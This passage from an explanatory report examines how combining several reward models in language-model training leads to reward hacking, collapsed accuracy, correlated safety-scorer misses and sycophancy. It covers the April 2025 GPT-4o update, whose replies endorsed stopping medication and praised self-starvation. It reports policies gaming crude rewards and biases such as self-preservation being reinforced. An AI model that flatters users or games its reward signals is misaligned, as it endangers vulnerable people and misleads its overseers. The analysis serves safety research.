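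These policies still beat the starting model, probably because the starting model's long answers often ran into the 512-token limit. But they missed most of the improvement that training on correctness alone would have brought. On programming problems, the combined reward made the model worse than before training. Qwen3-4B solved 45.9% of the problems before training and 59.3% after training on unit tests alone. When it was also rewarded for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, it solved only 35.0%, because many of its programs were fast but wrong.

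Some of the largest collapses came from unsound rewards. In one test, the auxiliary reward was 1 for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Llama-3.2-3B's success rate fell from 0.811 before training to 0.081. This is evidence about flawed rewards, but only the brevity and speed tests show what happens when both rewards measure something worthwhile. Even the brevity reward was crude, since the model trained on correctness alone averaged 310 tokens, well over the cut-off.

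The theorem does not cover the minimum rule, which gives no credit for earning just one reward, but the rule still failed. When both rewards are 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, and only a short correct answer earns anything. A model that usually needs a long derivation will rarely write a short correct answer except by guessing, so training probably reinforced guessing. Both rules protect against an overrated helpfulness score by giving nothing for a single success, but here that meant a long correct solution earned no more than a wrong one.

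Li and colleagues also tried a constraint that required at least half the responses to be short. Once the policy met it, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps, which left correctness as the only reward. The policy still ended up solving only 22.2% of the problems. A policy that has switched to guessing may therefore not recover when the incentive to be brief disappears, presumably because it no longer writes the worked solutions that training needs to reinforce.

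Adding a drift penalty, which most of the runs lacked, did not solve the problem either. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.01, the policy still collapsed, and with β set to 1 it hardly learned anything. Li and colleagues did not try values in between, so a better setting may exist.

A larger model, Qwen3-30B, was less affected by the brevity reward. Its accuracy was 0.579 with averaged rewards and 0.708 with the correctness reward alone. With the reward for negative answers, its accuracy matched that of the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 0.044, so greater ability can apparently delay a collapse without preventing it.

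### Crediting the auxiliary reward only after primary success

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, which they call gating. With a primary reward r_P and an auxiliary reward r_A, the combined reward is

R = r_P · (1 + λ·r_A) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. In the two-reward model, training under this rule ends with the policy always pursuing the primary reward, for any positive λ and any starting point, as long as primary success is possible.

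On these rewards, the gate differs from the minimum rule only in giving 0.5 to long correct answers. This difference raised success from 0.219 to 0.581, and responses were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone. Varying λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed accuracy only slightly.

Gating helped less with Llama models. The 3B and 8B models both reached an accuracy of 0.766 when trained on correctness alone, but only 0.657 and 0.627, respectively, with the gate. Several ungated rules gave results close to the gate's, and every method that shortened responses reduced accuracy. A gate prevents wrong answers from being rewarded for brevity, but it cannot make short solutions as reliable as long ones.

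Gating also requires choosing a primary reward. Li and colleagues do this automatically by training the starting model briefly on each reward alone and choosing the reward that changes the model least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that shortcuts are rare in a model's ordinary output, so a policy must change a lot to exploit one. The method chose correctness in every test, and the auxiliary rewards changed the Qwen models between 2.8 and 23 times as much as correctness did. They acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches the developer's true goal.

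### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues saw a similar collapse in mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2, which hid the fall in accuracy from anyone tracking only the combined reward.

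In their explanation, adding up the rewards hides which ones a response earned. A correct answer in the wrong format gets the same total as a wrong answer in the right format, so the training step treats them alike. Once short, well-formatted wrong answers dominate, few groups contain a correct answer for the policy to learn from.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. A component gets more weight when its average score lags behind the others, when its scores vary a lot relative to their average, and when it has stopped improving. The weight is proportional to the product of these three factors, so a component with several of these problems gains the most.

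| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average over three mathematics tests | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 46.0% |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 66.8% |

Fixed weights reduced the model's accuracy by a third, while adaptive weights improved it. But the model with fixed weights has the higher overall average, so a developer who judged the models on that figure would choose the wrong one. Both methods improved DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started at only 8.5% accuracy and reached 15.9% with fixed weights and 18.6% with adaptive weights.

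Adaptive weights treat a low score as a sign of a neglected goal. That may be dangerous when reward models have the faults described in the earlier sections. A biased reward model that gives good responses low scores would gain weight, which would amplify its bias. A safety model would tend to lose weight if it gave high scores, even if it did so only because it could not recognise the harm.

### Rewards with unequal spread

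A reward can also dominate training because its scores vary more than the others. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed how this happens under GRPO. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the group-relative advantage is

that reward's standard deviation / the standard deviation of the total reward

Suppose a developer adds two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, and its correlation is 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. Training therefore mostly follows the second reward, even though the developer gave both the same weight.

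Their method, also called MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

A_i = sum over k of (r_k for response i − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k)

Both correlations then become 0.71, whatever units the rewards use.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One English output scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations over the original model's 35.6% of the time. When each score was normalised separately, readability was 0.69 and accuracy 0.66, and GPT-4o-mini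 chose the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

Combining the rewards badly was only part of this failure. The Japanese readability score also gave English text 0.99, though it is not a valid measure of English text. The unequal spread gave that error more influence over training than it would otherwise have had.

Equalising the rewards' spread does not make them equally easy to earn. In Li and colleagues' brevity test on Qwen3-4B, MO-GRPO solved 21.7% of the problems, about the same as simple averaging. MO-GRPO did better in their two-reward model when the rewards were more compatible. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, it could keep the primary behaviour when η was above 0.18, depending on the starting policy.

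Separate normalisation could also exaggerate small differences in safety scores. If four responses score 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 for safety, the last gets a safety advantage of +1.73, just as it would if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. A difference that may be just random error then has as much influence as the difference between a dangerous answer and a safe one.

### Interference between objectives

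*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine methods of combining rewards, including weighted sums, constraints, and methods that adjust the training step directly. It counts a run as showing interference if one objective falls clearly from its peak while another improves.

They also derive a rule for predicting which objectives will fall. After a small training step,

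change in the average of r_k ≈ step size × average over prompts of Cov(r_k, R)

where the covariance is positive if responses with a higher combined reward R also tend to score higher on component k. In the earlier example of the user who wants to lose ten kilos, the covariance with the combined reward is 0.07 for helpfulness and 0.02 for safety. Training therefore raises both averages, although it also makes the crash diet more likely. If the developer lowered the safety weight from 0.4 to below 0.32, the covariance for safety would turn negative and training would make the answers less safe on average.

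In the main experiment, Lu and Jiang trained small models on rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness in mathematics. Interference appeared in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that got worse. To check that training wasn't just unstable, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they added the other two rewards with equal weights.

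Similar losses occurred in other tasks. Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

Combining rewards is not always harmful, and in some image models a second reward has reduced hacking. Eighteen of the 19 runs with interference involved the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods tested, including Lu and Jiang's own, improved all three objectives, and only the plain weighted sum caused interference. Their analysis suggests that training is more likely to stall in a poor solution when the model assigns low probability to the best response. This is consistent with the two-reward model, where a low primary success rate makes the auxiliary behaviour harder to avoid.

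The covariance rule has limited use as a warning because it predicts the effect of only one small training step. Accuracy in mathematics fell well below its peak and the summaries collapsed, even though the covariance for those objectives was almost never negative on individual prompts. Lu and Jiang built a controller, COVER, that raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a chosen target. With the highest target, accuracy fell 0.101 below its peak instead of 0.149, but the summaries still collapsed.

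### Whether this extends to harm

Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong answers, poor translations and useless summaries. However, Lu and Jiang included one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness. They found no interference, and harmlessness was 0.999 before and after training.

This result is very limited evidence about harm. The harmlessness score came from a classifier for toxic language, so polite instructions for a crime could get an almost perfect score. The helpfulness score only counted words, up to 120. COVER raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25, because its covariance was close to zero, but the harmlessness score did not change. A controller like this reacts the same way whether a model is already safe or the classifier is missing the harm.

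Experiments described in earlier sections come closer. Huang and colleagues got fewer harmless answers as they shifted weight from harmlessness to helpfulness, and the Qwen team's model gave fewer safe answers once the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. Combining rewards can clearly reduce safety. But in both cases, a helpful answer to a malicious request may be harmful in itself, so the results don't show that safety fell because its reward was harder to earn.

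The two-reward model suggests a different problem for openly dangerous requests. A refusal earns the safety reward almost every time, while an answer that is both useful and safe is harder to write. Because safety would then be the easier reward to earn, a rule that gave both rewards equal credit could lead the policy to refuse everything. This is an inference from the model, not an experimental finding. The Qwen team's safety-only run did end in near-total refusal, but it did not test how two rewards combine.

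Harm would be more likely if approval were easy to earn and a high safety score were hard to get. Suppose a user describes a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Agreeing might please the user every time. To reply safely, the policy has to notice the danger and explain it well, and some attempts will fail. With the compatibility and success rate used earlier, averaging the rewards would favour agreement by the same 0.045. But if the safety model gave full marks to any refusal, a high safety score would be easy to get again. So the risk is greatest where a refusal doesn't count as a safe reply, or where the policy often fails to notice danger in a conversation.

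Gating could help in such cases, but only if the developer picks the right primary reward. Take the earlier example of breaking into an email account, where the safe answer scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, and the harmful answer scores 0.9 and 0. With λ = 1, the gate gives these results:

| Primary reward | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Harmful answer ranks first when its safety score is |
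|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.75 | 0 | above 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.45 | above 0.11 |

The equal-weight sum fails when the safety model's error exceeds 0.60. The gate can withstand a larger error if safety is the primary reward, but hardly any if helpfulness is. With helpfulness as the primary reward, the harmful answer would rank first even with correct scores if the safe answer's helpfulness were below 0.45.

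A safety gate has a drawback too, because a refusal that helps nobody still earns a reward of 0.5. Lowering λ makes the gate more resistant to errors in the safety score but brings a refusal's reward closer to that of a useful safe answer. Li and colleagues did not train a chat model with such a gate, and they leave several primary goals to future work. Medical advice has at least two primary goals, since an answer can contain no dangerous instructions and still harm someone by being wrong.

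## When the reward models share the same errors

One reason to use several reward models is that one safety scorer may catch a harmful answer that another misses. This works only if the scorers tend to miss different answers.

### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose two safety scorers each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and a developer rejects any output that either one flags. If the misses are independent, both scorers miss only 1% of harmful outputs. In general, the share that both miss is

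p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

where p is the share that each scorer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.8, this is 0.01 + 0.072, or 8.2%. An independent second scorer would catch 90% of what the first one missed, but this one catches only 18%.

Adding more scorers may not help. The correlation would also be 0.8 if every scorer of this type missed the same 8.2% or so of harmful outputs and each missed another 2% of the rest at random. Each scorer would then miss about 10% of harmful outputs, and ten of them would still all miss the same 8.2%. Ten independent scorers with the same individual miss rate would all miss only about one harmful output in ten billion.

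When the reward models share the same errors, training favours the harmful outputs that all of them miss. Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are harmful at first. The reward is the average of two safety scores, and harmful outputs get an extra 0.2 for helpfulness. Each safety score is 1 if the scorer passes an output and 0 if it flags it. Both scorers pass every safe output, so safe outputs get 1.0. A harmful output gets 1.2 if both scorers miss it, 0.7 if one does and 0.2 if neither does, so it beats a safe output only when both miss it. The table shows what happens if the policy fully maximises this reward minus the drift penalty.

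| | Independent misses | Misses correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs before training | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful outputs after training, β = 0.1 | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| Harmful outputs after training, β = 0.05 | 5.7% | 33% |
| Share of harmful outputs that both scorers miss, before training | 1% | 8.2% |
| Share of harmful outputs that both scorers miss, after training, β = 0.1 | 89% | 99.7% |

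With β at 0.1, training reduces harm because it removes the harmful outputs that at least one scorer catches. The scorers miss almost all of the harmful outputs that remain. In the correlated case, a developer who used the same two scorers to check the finished policy would find harm in about 0.02% of outputs, when the true rate is 6.3%. Independent scorers don't fully prevent harm either, because the few harmful outputs that both miss also become more common when the drift penalty is weaker.

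### Where shared errors come from

Two reward models can share errors because they were built from the same language model. Christian and colleagues, for example, found that reward models with a common base ranked words more similarly. Reward models can also share preference data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that more than 501 public reward models had been trained on the HH-RLHF collection by October 2026. Even separate datasets can pass on the same mistake if their annotators had the same habits, such as marking harmless dialect as offensive, or if one AI judge labelled both.

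The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models answering exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the average agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

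Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

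Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer when it looks plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by comparing how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer to the same question. Its basic measure divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. For the two safety scorers above, the result would be 5% if their misses were independent and 69% if their misses had a correlation of 0.8.

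Exam results do not show the correlation between two safety scorers. A scorer that only decides whether an output is harmful can miss harm in just one way, so two scorers that miss the same output always agree. The important measure is therefore how often they miss the same outputs. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure does not measure this, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong.

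The results apply more directly to AI judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most. In reinforcement learning, a judge related to the policy could approve the mistakes the policy is most likely to make.

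### Many scores from one network

Several component rewards can also be outputs of a single network. ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs, is an example. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it on an existing preference model and kept that model's parameters fixed. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of internal features, h(x, y), and each output is a different weighted sum of them:

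r_k(x, y) = w_k · h(x, y)

If the network produces the same features for a coded insult and a harmless remark, all 19 outputs score them identically, so no weighting of those outputs can give them different scores.

The outputs were trained on more varied labels. About 200 people in the United States rated the data for five outputs, and GPT-4 rated the data for another five, including honesty and truthfulness. The safety output was trained on a third dataset, whose responses are labeled safe or unsafe. Even so, most of the outputs correlated strongly with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each output, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. Like the product-of-experts method, this works only for a feature that developers already know to remove.

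A forum analysis in 2026 reported a correlation of 0.86 between ArmoRM's safety and honesty outputs across 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF. This figure is doubtful because the analysis also named outputs such as "engagement", "relevance" and "harmlessness", which are not among the 19 that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list, so it may have mislabeled the outputs. Even with the right labels, a correlation between scores would not show a correlation between errors, because safe responses may often be honest too, and then the scores of two perfect scorers would also correlate. Measuring shared errors requires human ratings of both qualities, which can be subtracted from the model's scores to check whether the remaining errors correlate.

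Researchers train policies on these outputs as if they were separate rewards. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small Llama model on equally weighted pairs of ArmoRM outputs, such as honesty and safety. It then evaluated the policy on five ArmoRM outputs, three of which were not used in training. ArmoRM computes those three from the same internal features as the training outputs, so a policy that had learned to exploit an error in the features could appear to improve on the unused outputs as well.

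### Testing what a reward model's features record

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) test these internal features with a benchmark called MRMBench, which covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier to predict human labels from the model's features. The classifier has the same form as one of ArmoRM's outputs, so its accuracy suggests how well such an output could work.

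On the easier, two-label version of the harmlessness test, the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9%, Eurus-RM-7B scored 82.2% and RM-Gemma-2B scored 54.5%. Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary language model of similar size to RM-Gemma-2B, scored 68.7%. A safety output built on RM-Gemma-2B's features would probably be close to useless, even though RM-Gemma-2B scored slightly higher than GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B on helpfulness.

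Wang, Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to capture several qualities at once. This fits GPM's scores of 87.3% for harmlessness but 51.5% for correctness on a harder version of the test, which has three labels per quality. However, comparing scores across qualities is risky because the tests differ in difficulty and in how common each label is. On the easy version, five reward models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, which is probably what a classifier would get by always choosing the more common label.

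A good result on the benchmark shows that the information is present in a reward model's features, but it may have little effect on the final score. For example, the features may encode that a response is harmful without this lowering the score much. A poor result is therefore more informative for a developer who plans to take several scores from one network.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

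Tanwar and Atanasova studied what happens inside a reward model that learns two goals. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on HH-RLHF. A third learned only from helpfulness choices, a third only from harmlessness choices, and a third from both. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better response first.

| What the better response does | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
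|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refuses an offensive request | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Answers a safe request that sounds dangerous | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

The two single-purpose models made opposite errors here, but the helpfulness model still could not serve as a backup for a safety model, because it scored the dangerous answer above a refusal almost every time. A third or fourth component gives a second check on harm only if it measures harm.

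Tanwar and Atanasova examined the mixed models' neurons, the units that each produce a number, to find out how the models store the two goals. They picked the 10% with the highest average activity on helpfulness data and the 10% with the highest on harmlessness data, then set each group's outputs to zero. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness model lost about 12 points of accuracy on safety tests and gained slightly on helpfulness tests. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness model lost about 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on safety tests. They concluded that each group promotes its own goal and suppresses the other.

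The accuracy gains from removing the neurons are weak evidence of suppression. The helpfulness model ranked refusals of dangerous requests correctly only 0.2% of the time, so almost any damage would bring it closer to 50%. In all eight safety tests, removing the neurons moved both single-purpose models closer to random guessing, lowering high accuracies and raising low ones. Tanwar and Atanasova observed that the remaining scores clustered around zero. The neurons clearly affect the score, but this pattern would appear even if neither group suppressed the other goal.

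A second experiment gives better evidence of conflict. About half the neurons linked to the two goals were the same, compared with 30% for randomly chosen groups. In the mixed models, setting the shared neurons to zero lowered safety test scores by 10 points, while removing the neurons specific to one goal lowered them by about one point or less. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. They scored each test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on safety tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. It was −0.04 on helpfulness tests, so the evidence of conflict comes almost entirely from the safety tests.

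These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be able to learn both goals without one interfering with the other. The result is still a reason to train separate reward models for helpfulness and harm, as Meta did for Llama 2, because using one network for both can make the safety score less reliable before the scores are even combined.

### A bias that comes with better writing

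Several reward models can all reinforce the same bias in a policy even when none of them favours that bias itself. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied policies whose biased responses were better written than their unbiased ones. Human annotators and reward models preferred the biased responses for their quality, so optimisation increased the bias along with the quality. This happened with all nine biases tested under best-of-n, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

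The researchers repeated one test with four outside reward models that had not been trained on the policy's responses. In matched pairs with similar content, all four scored the unbiased version higher. They still selected biased responses more often as n grew, because the policy's unbiased responses were worse than its biased ones.

Adding more reward models would not solve the problem if they all reward good writing more than they penalise bias. Suppose, for illustration, that each model gives the biased response one point more than the unbiased one for its writing and takes off 0.2 points for its bias. The biased response then leads by 0.8 points whether developers average two such models or twenty. The models agree because they all correctly score the better writing higher. A separate component that detects the bias could change the ranking, but only if developers know which bias to look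 for and give the component enough weight.

Hahm and colleagues also tried three methods meant to make reward models more robust. InfoRM is designed to filter out irrelevant features, RRM changes the training data to separate real quality from accidental cues, and WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one. During policy training, the share of biased responses started at 19% and reached 100% with WARM, but peaked at 59% with InfoRM and 67% with RRM. Quality also improved much less with InfoRM and RRM. Their policies beat the starting model in at most 64% and 70% of comparisons, respectively, compared with more than 90% for WARM.

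Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model slowed the growth of the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved less. Whether the bias grew depended on its link to quality. Best-of-16 still raised the share of biased responses from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better than unbiased ones, but the share did not rise when the two were about equally good.

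The researchers created this link on purpose and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. It could if the text that teaches a model to write well also has a particular slant. The experiment shows that agreement among unbiased reward models does not rule out bias, but it does not measure how common the problem is.

### Ensembles

The usual remedy for errors in a reward model is an ensemble, meaning several reward models that score the same quality and whose scores a developer combines. If K scores have errors of equal variance σ² and each pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

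σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging only reduces it to 84%, and adding more models can't bring it below 80%.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of reward models that shared a base model with ensembles whose members did not. At each of three sizes, they trained a small language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on familiar data. On new outputs, however, two reward models with different bases picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

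Ensembles worked best when their members were built on different base models. When summarising online posts, best-of-n with the largest of these reward models beat the starting policy 90.0% of the time with different bases, 87.3% with a shared base and 85.3% with a single reward model, as judged by a larger reward model. Penalising disagreement between members gave about the same results as simply averaging their scores.

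Reward hacking continued when all the reward models in an ensemble made the same mistake. A chat policy trained with an ensemble came to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length under one ensemble, while under another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves a policy toward outputs unfamiliar to the reward models, where they all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Penalizing disagreement does not help in this case, because the models agree.

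The model used to evaluate a policy can also share the reward models' errors. The larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, detected less reward hacking than PaLM-2 did, a language model that was not trained on that data. A developer who tests a policy with a model similar to its reward model is likely to underestimate reward hacking.

These experiments show that varying the base model helps, though every base model was trained on samples of the same text collection. Ensembles whose members differ in training text, annotators and method might do better. The experiments tested summaries and general helpfulness, so they do not show how far ensembles reduce harmful output.

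### Merged reward models

Running an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computing as running one, so researchers have recently tried to build the ensemble's variety into a single model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) make eight copies of certain layers in a network. One copy processes all text, while a router sends each piece of text to some of the other seven, which lets them specialise. After training the network on preference data, they take a weighted average of the copies to produce one ordinary reward model.

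On a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, the best version ranked 57.6% of helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ensembles of four reward models. During policy training, versions that used four or six of the specialised copies at a time generally earned a higher gold score than the ensembles or WARM. That score still fell after its peak, so some reward hacking remained.

The gains on harmlessness are less convincing. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base, merging raised accuracy on harmlessness pairs from 38.6% to 50.8%, which is no better than guessing. The gold reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, that setup led to underestimates of reward hacking.

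Fu and Xue recognise that ensembles and WARM can fail when their members share biases. Their own method does little to remove the sources of those biases, because all eight copies start identical and learn from the same preferences. Merging may smooth out the errors of individual copies, but an error that all of them learned would remain.

Developers can measure shared errors by counting the known harmful outputs that all the scorers miss. With 200 such outputs and the miss rates used earlier, two scorers with independent errors would both miss about 2, and two whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would both miss about 16. The outputs need to come from the trained policy, since training changes which errors matter. People also have to find the harmful ones without the scorers' help, or the sample will leave out the outputs that every scorer misses.

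## Harm in chat assistants trained on several rewards

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the term narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals. OpenAI used it more broadly in its account of the update, to include behaviours such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive acts. The broader meaning matters for safety because a reply can encourage a reckless plan without endorsing a false belief.

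### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT at the time. When OpenAI updates such a model, it tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them. The April update changed how training used feedback from users, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and the age of the training data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

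The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. To reduce the problem quickly, it changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's longer account, on 2 May, said that each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward used user ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable replies, so it had probably made the shift larger.

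Two changes can each pass a test and still fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.2 above an agreeing one, while the user-approval reward scores the agreeing reply 0.5 higher. One change gives user approval 20% of the total weight. The other adds memory, which lets the policy agree in more personal ways, and this halves the frank reply's advantage under the primary reward to 0.1.

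| Changes made | Which reply has the higher combined reward |
|---|---|
| Neither | Frank, by 0.20 |
| User approval only | Frank, by 0.06 |
| Memory only | Frank, by 0.10 |
| Both | Agreeing, by 0.02 |

Training on group-relative advantages can turn even a lead of 0.02 into a strong push towards agreement. Winning approval may also be easier than giving a sound answer, which would favour agreement even if user ratings were accurate. OpenAI's two statements do not give the weights or the rule for combining the rewards, so nobody outside the company can put real numbers in this table.

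OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model did well on fixed tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in a trial with a small number of users. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval should therefore do well in the trial whether or not its replies are good for people.

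None of the tests that OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

### How far OpenAI's explanation goes

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The company had changed several things at once, and it published no experiment that added or removed only the new reward.

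Memory and the system prompt may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Before the rollback, OpenAI made an emergency change to the prompt that was meant to remove much of the harm. Even if the change worked, it would not show that the old prompt was the cause, since an instruction can also suppress a habit that came from training.

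The sycophancy may also have started before the final update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes a post in which chief executive Sam Altman said the "last couple" of GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic. If so, the reward added in the final update cannot explain all of the sycophancy. It is also unclear how new that reward was. OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, while its second describes an additional reward based on those ratings.

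The claim that OpenAI's primary reward held back sycophancy is the hardest to check, because OpenAI did not say what that reward was. An ordinary preference model would be a weak safeguard. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic in which preference models often favoured well-written answers that affirmed a misconception over more accurate ones. If OpenAI's primary reward resembled those models, it may have held back only some kinds of sycophancy.

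### Documented harm, and tests since the rollback

Users shared many harmful replies from the April version. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. It told another, who said they had stopped theirs and were hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Some of these users were testing the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. Such tests show that the model could write dangerous replies, but not that anyone acted on them.

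There are reports of serious harm to real people, though none can be tied to this update. A Georgetown Law brief summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that ChatGPT told a man to stop taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug and to take more ketamine. Another man, who had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot and later died after charging at police with a knife. The brief does not say that either man was using the version that OpenAI withdrew after four days.

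The lawsuits have the same limit, because they concern the model in general and a win for the families would not show what the thumbs reward did. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that tracks incidents at technology companies, lists seven suits from November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic. A jury may soon consider chatbot sycophancy more broadly. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the issue will go before one in a separate case, brought by the parents of a teenager named Adam Raine.

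After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that problems with a model's personality or honesty could block a launch even when user trials looked good, and that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either statement whether it had stopped using thumbs ratings as a reward. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. A later test by a TechRadar journalist, *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, found less sycophancy than some users complained of, but it used only five prompts.

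### User approval as a reward

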